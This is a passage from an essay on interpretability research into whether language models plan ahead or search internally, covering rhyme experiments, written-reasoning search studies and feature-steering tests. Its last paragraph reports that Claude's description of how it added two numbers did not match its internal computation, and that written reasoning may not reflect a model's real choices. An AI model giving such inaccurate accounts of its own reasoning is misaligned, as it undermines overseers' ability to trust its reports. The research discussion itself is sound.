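In chess, Stockfish approximates the computationally demanding target well, but nobody can compute the best second line of a poem, and many lines may be equally good. Researchers therefore choose tasks with one predictable later word, such as a rhyme or the name of a profession. But a model can often produce that word directly from stored patterns, such as the association between "financial records" and "accountant". These tasks can show whether the model represents the word before writing it, but they rarely require the model to compare the consequences of different choices.

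A better test would make one candidate word cause a problem later in the line. Researchers could give Claude the carrot couplet and forbid comparisons in the second line, which would rule out its usual way of reaching "rabbit". If the model compares what would follow from each word, the "habit" features should become stronger than the "rabbit" features at the line break, before it writes the second line. Artificially restoring the features for comparisons should then reverse the change. This would still test only two short continuations, but it would isolate the effect of their consequences, which the existing rhyme experiments don't do.

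Written reasoning creates a different difficulty, because the search can take place in the text instead of inside a single forward pass. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer transformers to write out a search that follows one branch to a dead end and then returns to an earlier choice. The transformers learned to do this at every graph size tested, although learning was still harder on larger graphs. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer networks on a path-finding task like Brinkmann's. The network writes the path from the goal back to the root and then reverses it, so extra written steps replace extra layers.

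When a model solves a hard planning problem after writing pages of reasoning, its success is therefore little evidence that it searches internally. The text isn't a reliable record of the internal computation either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but its features showed that it had combined a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit. A model may likewise write out a comparison of options that doesn't affect its choice, or compare options internally without writing the comparison down.
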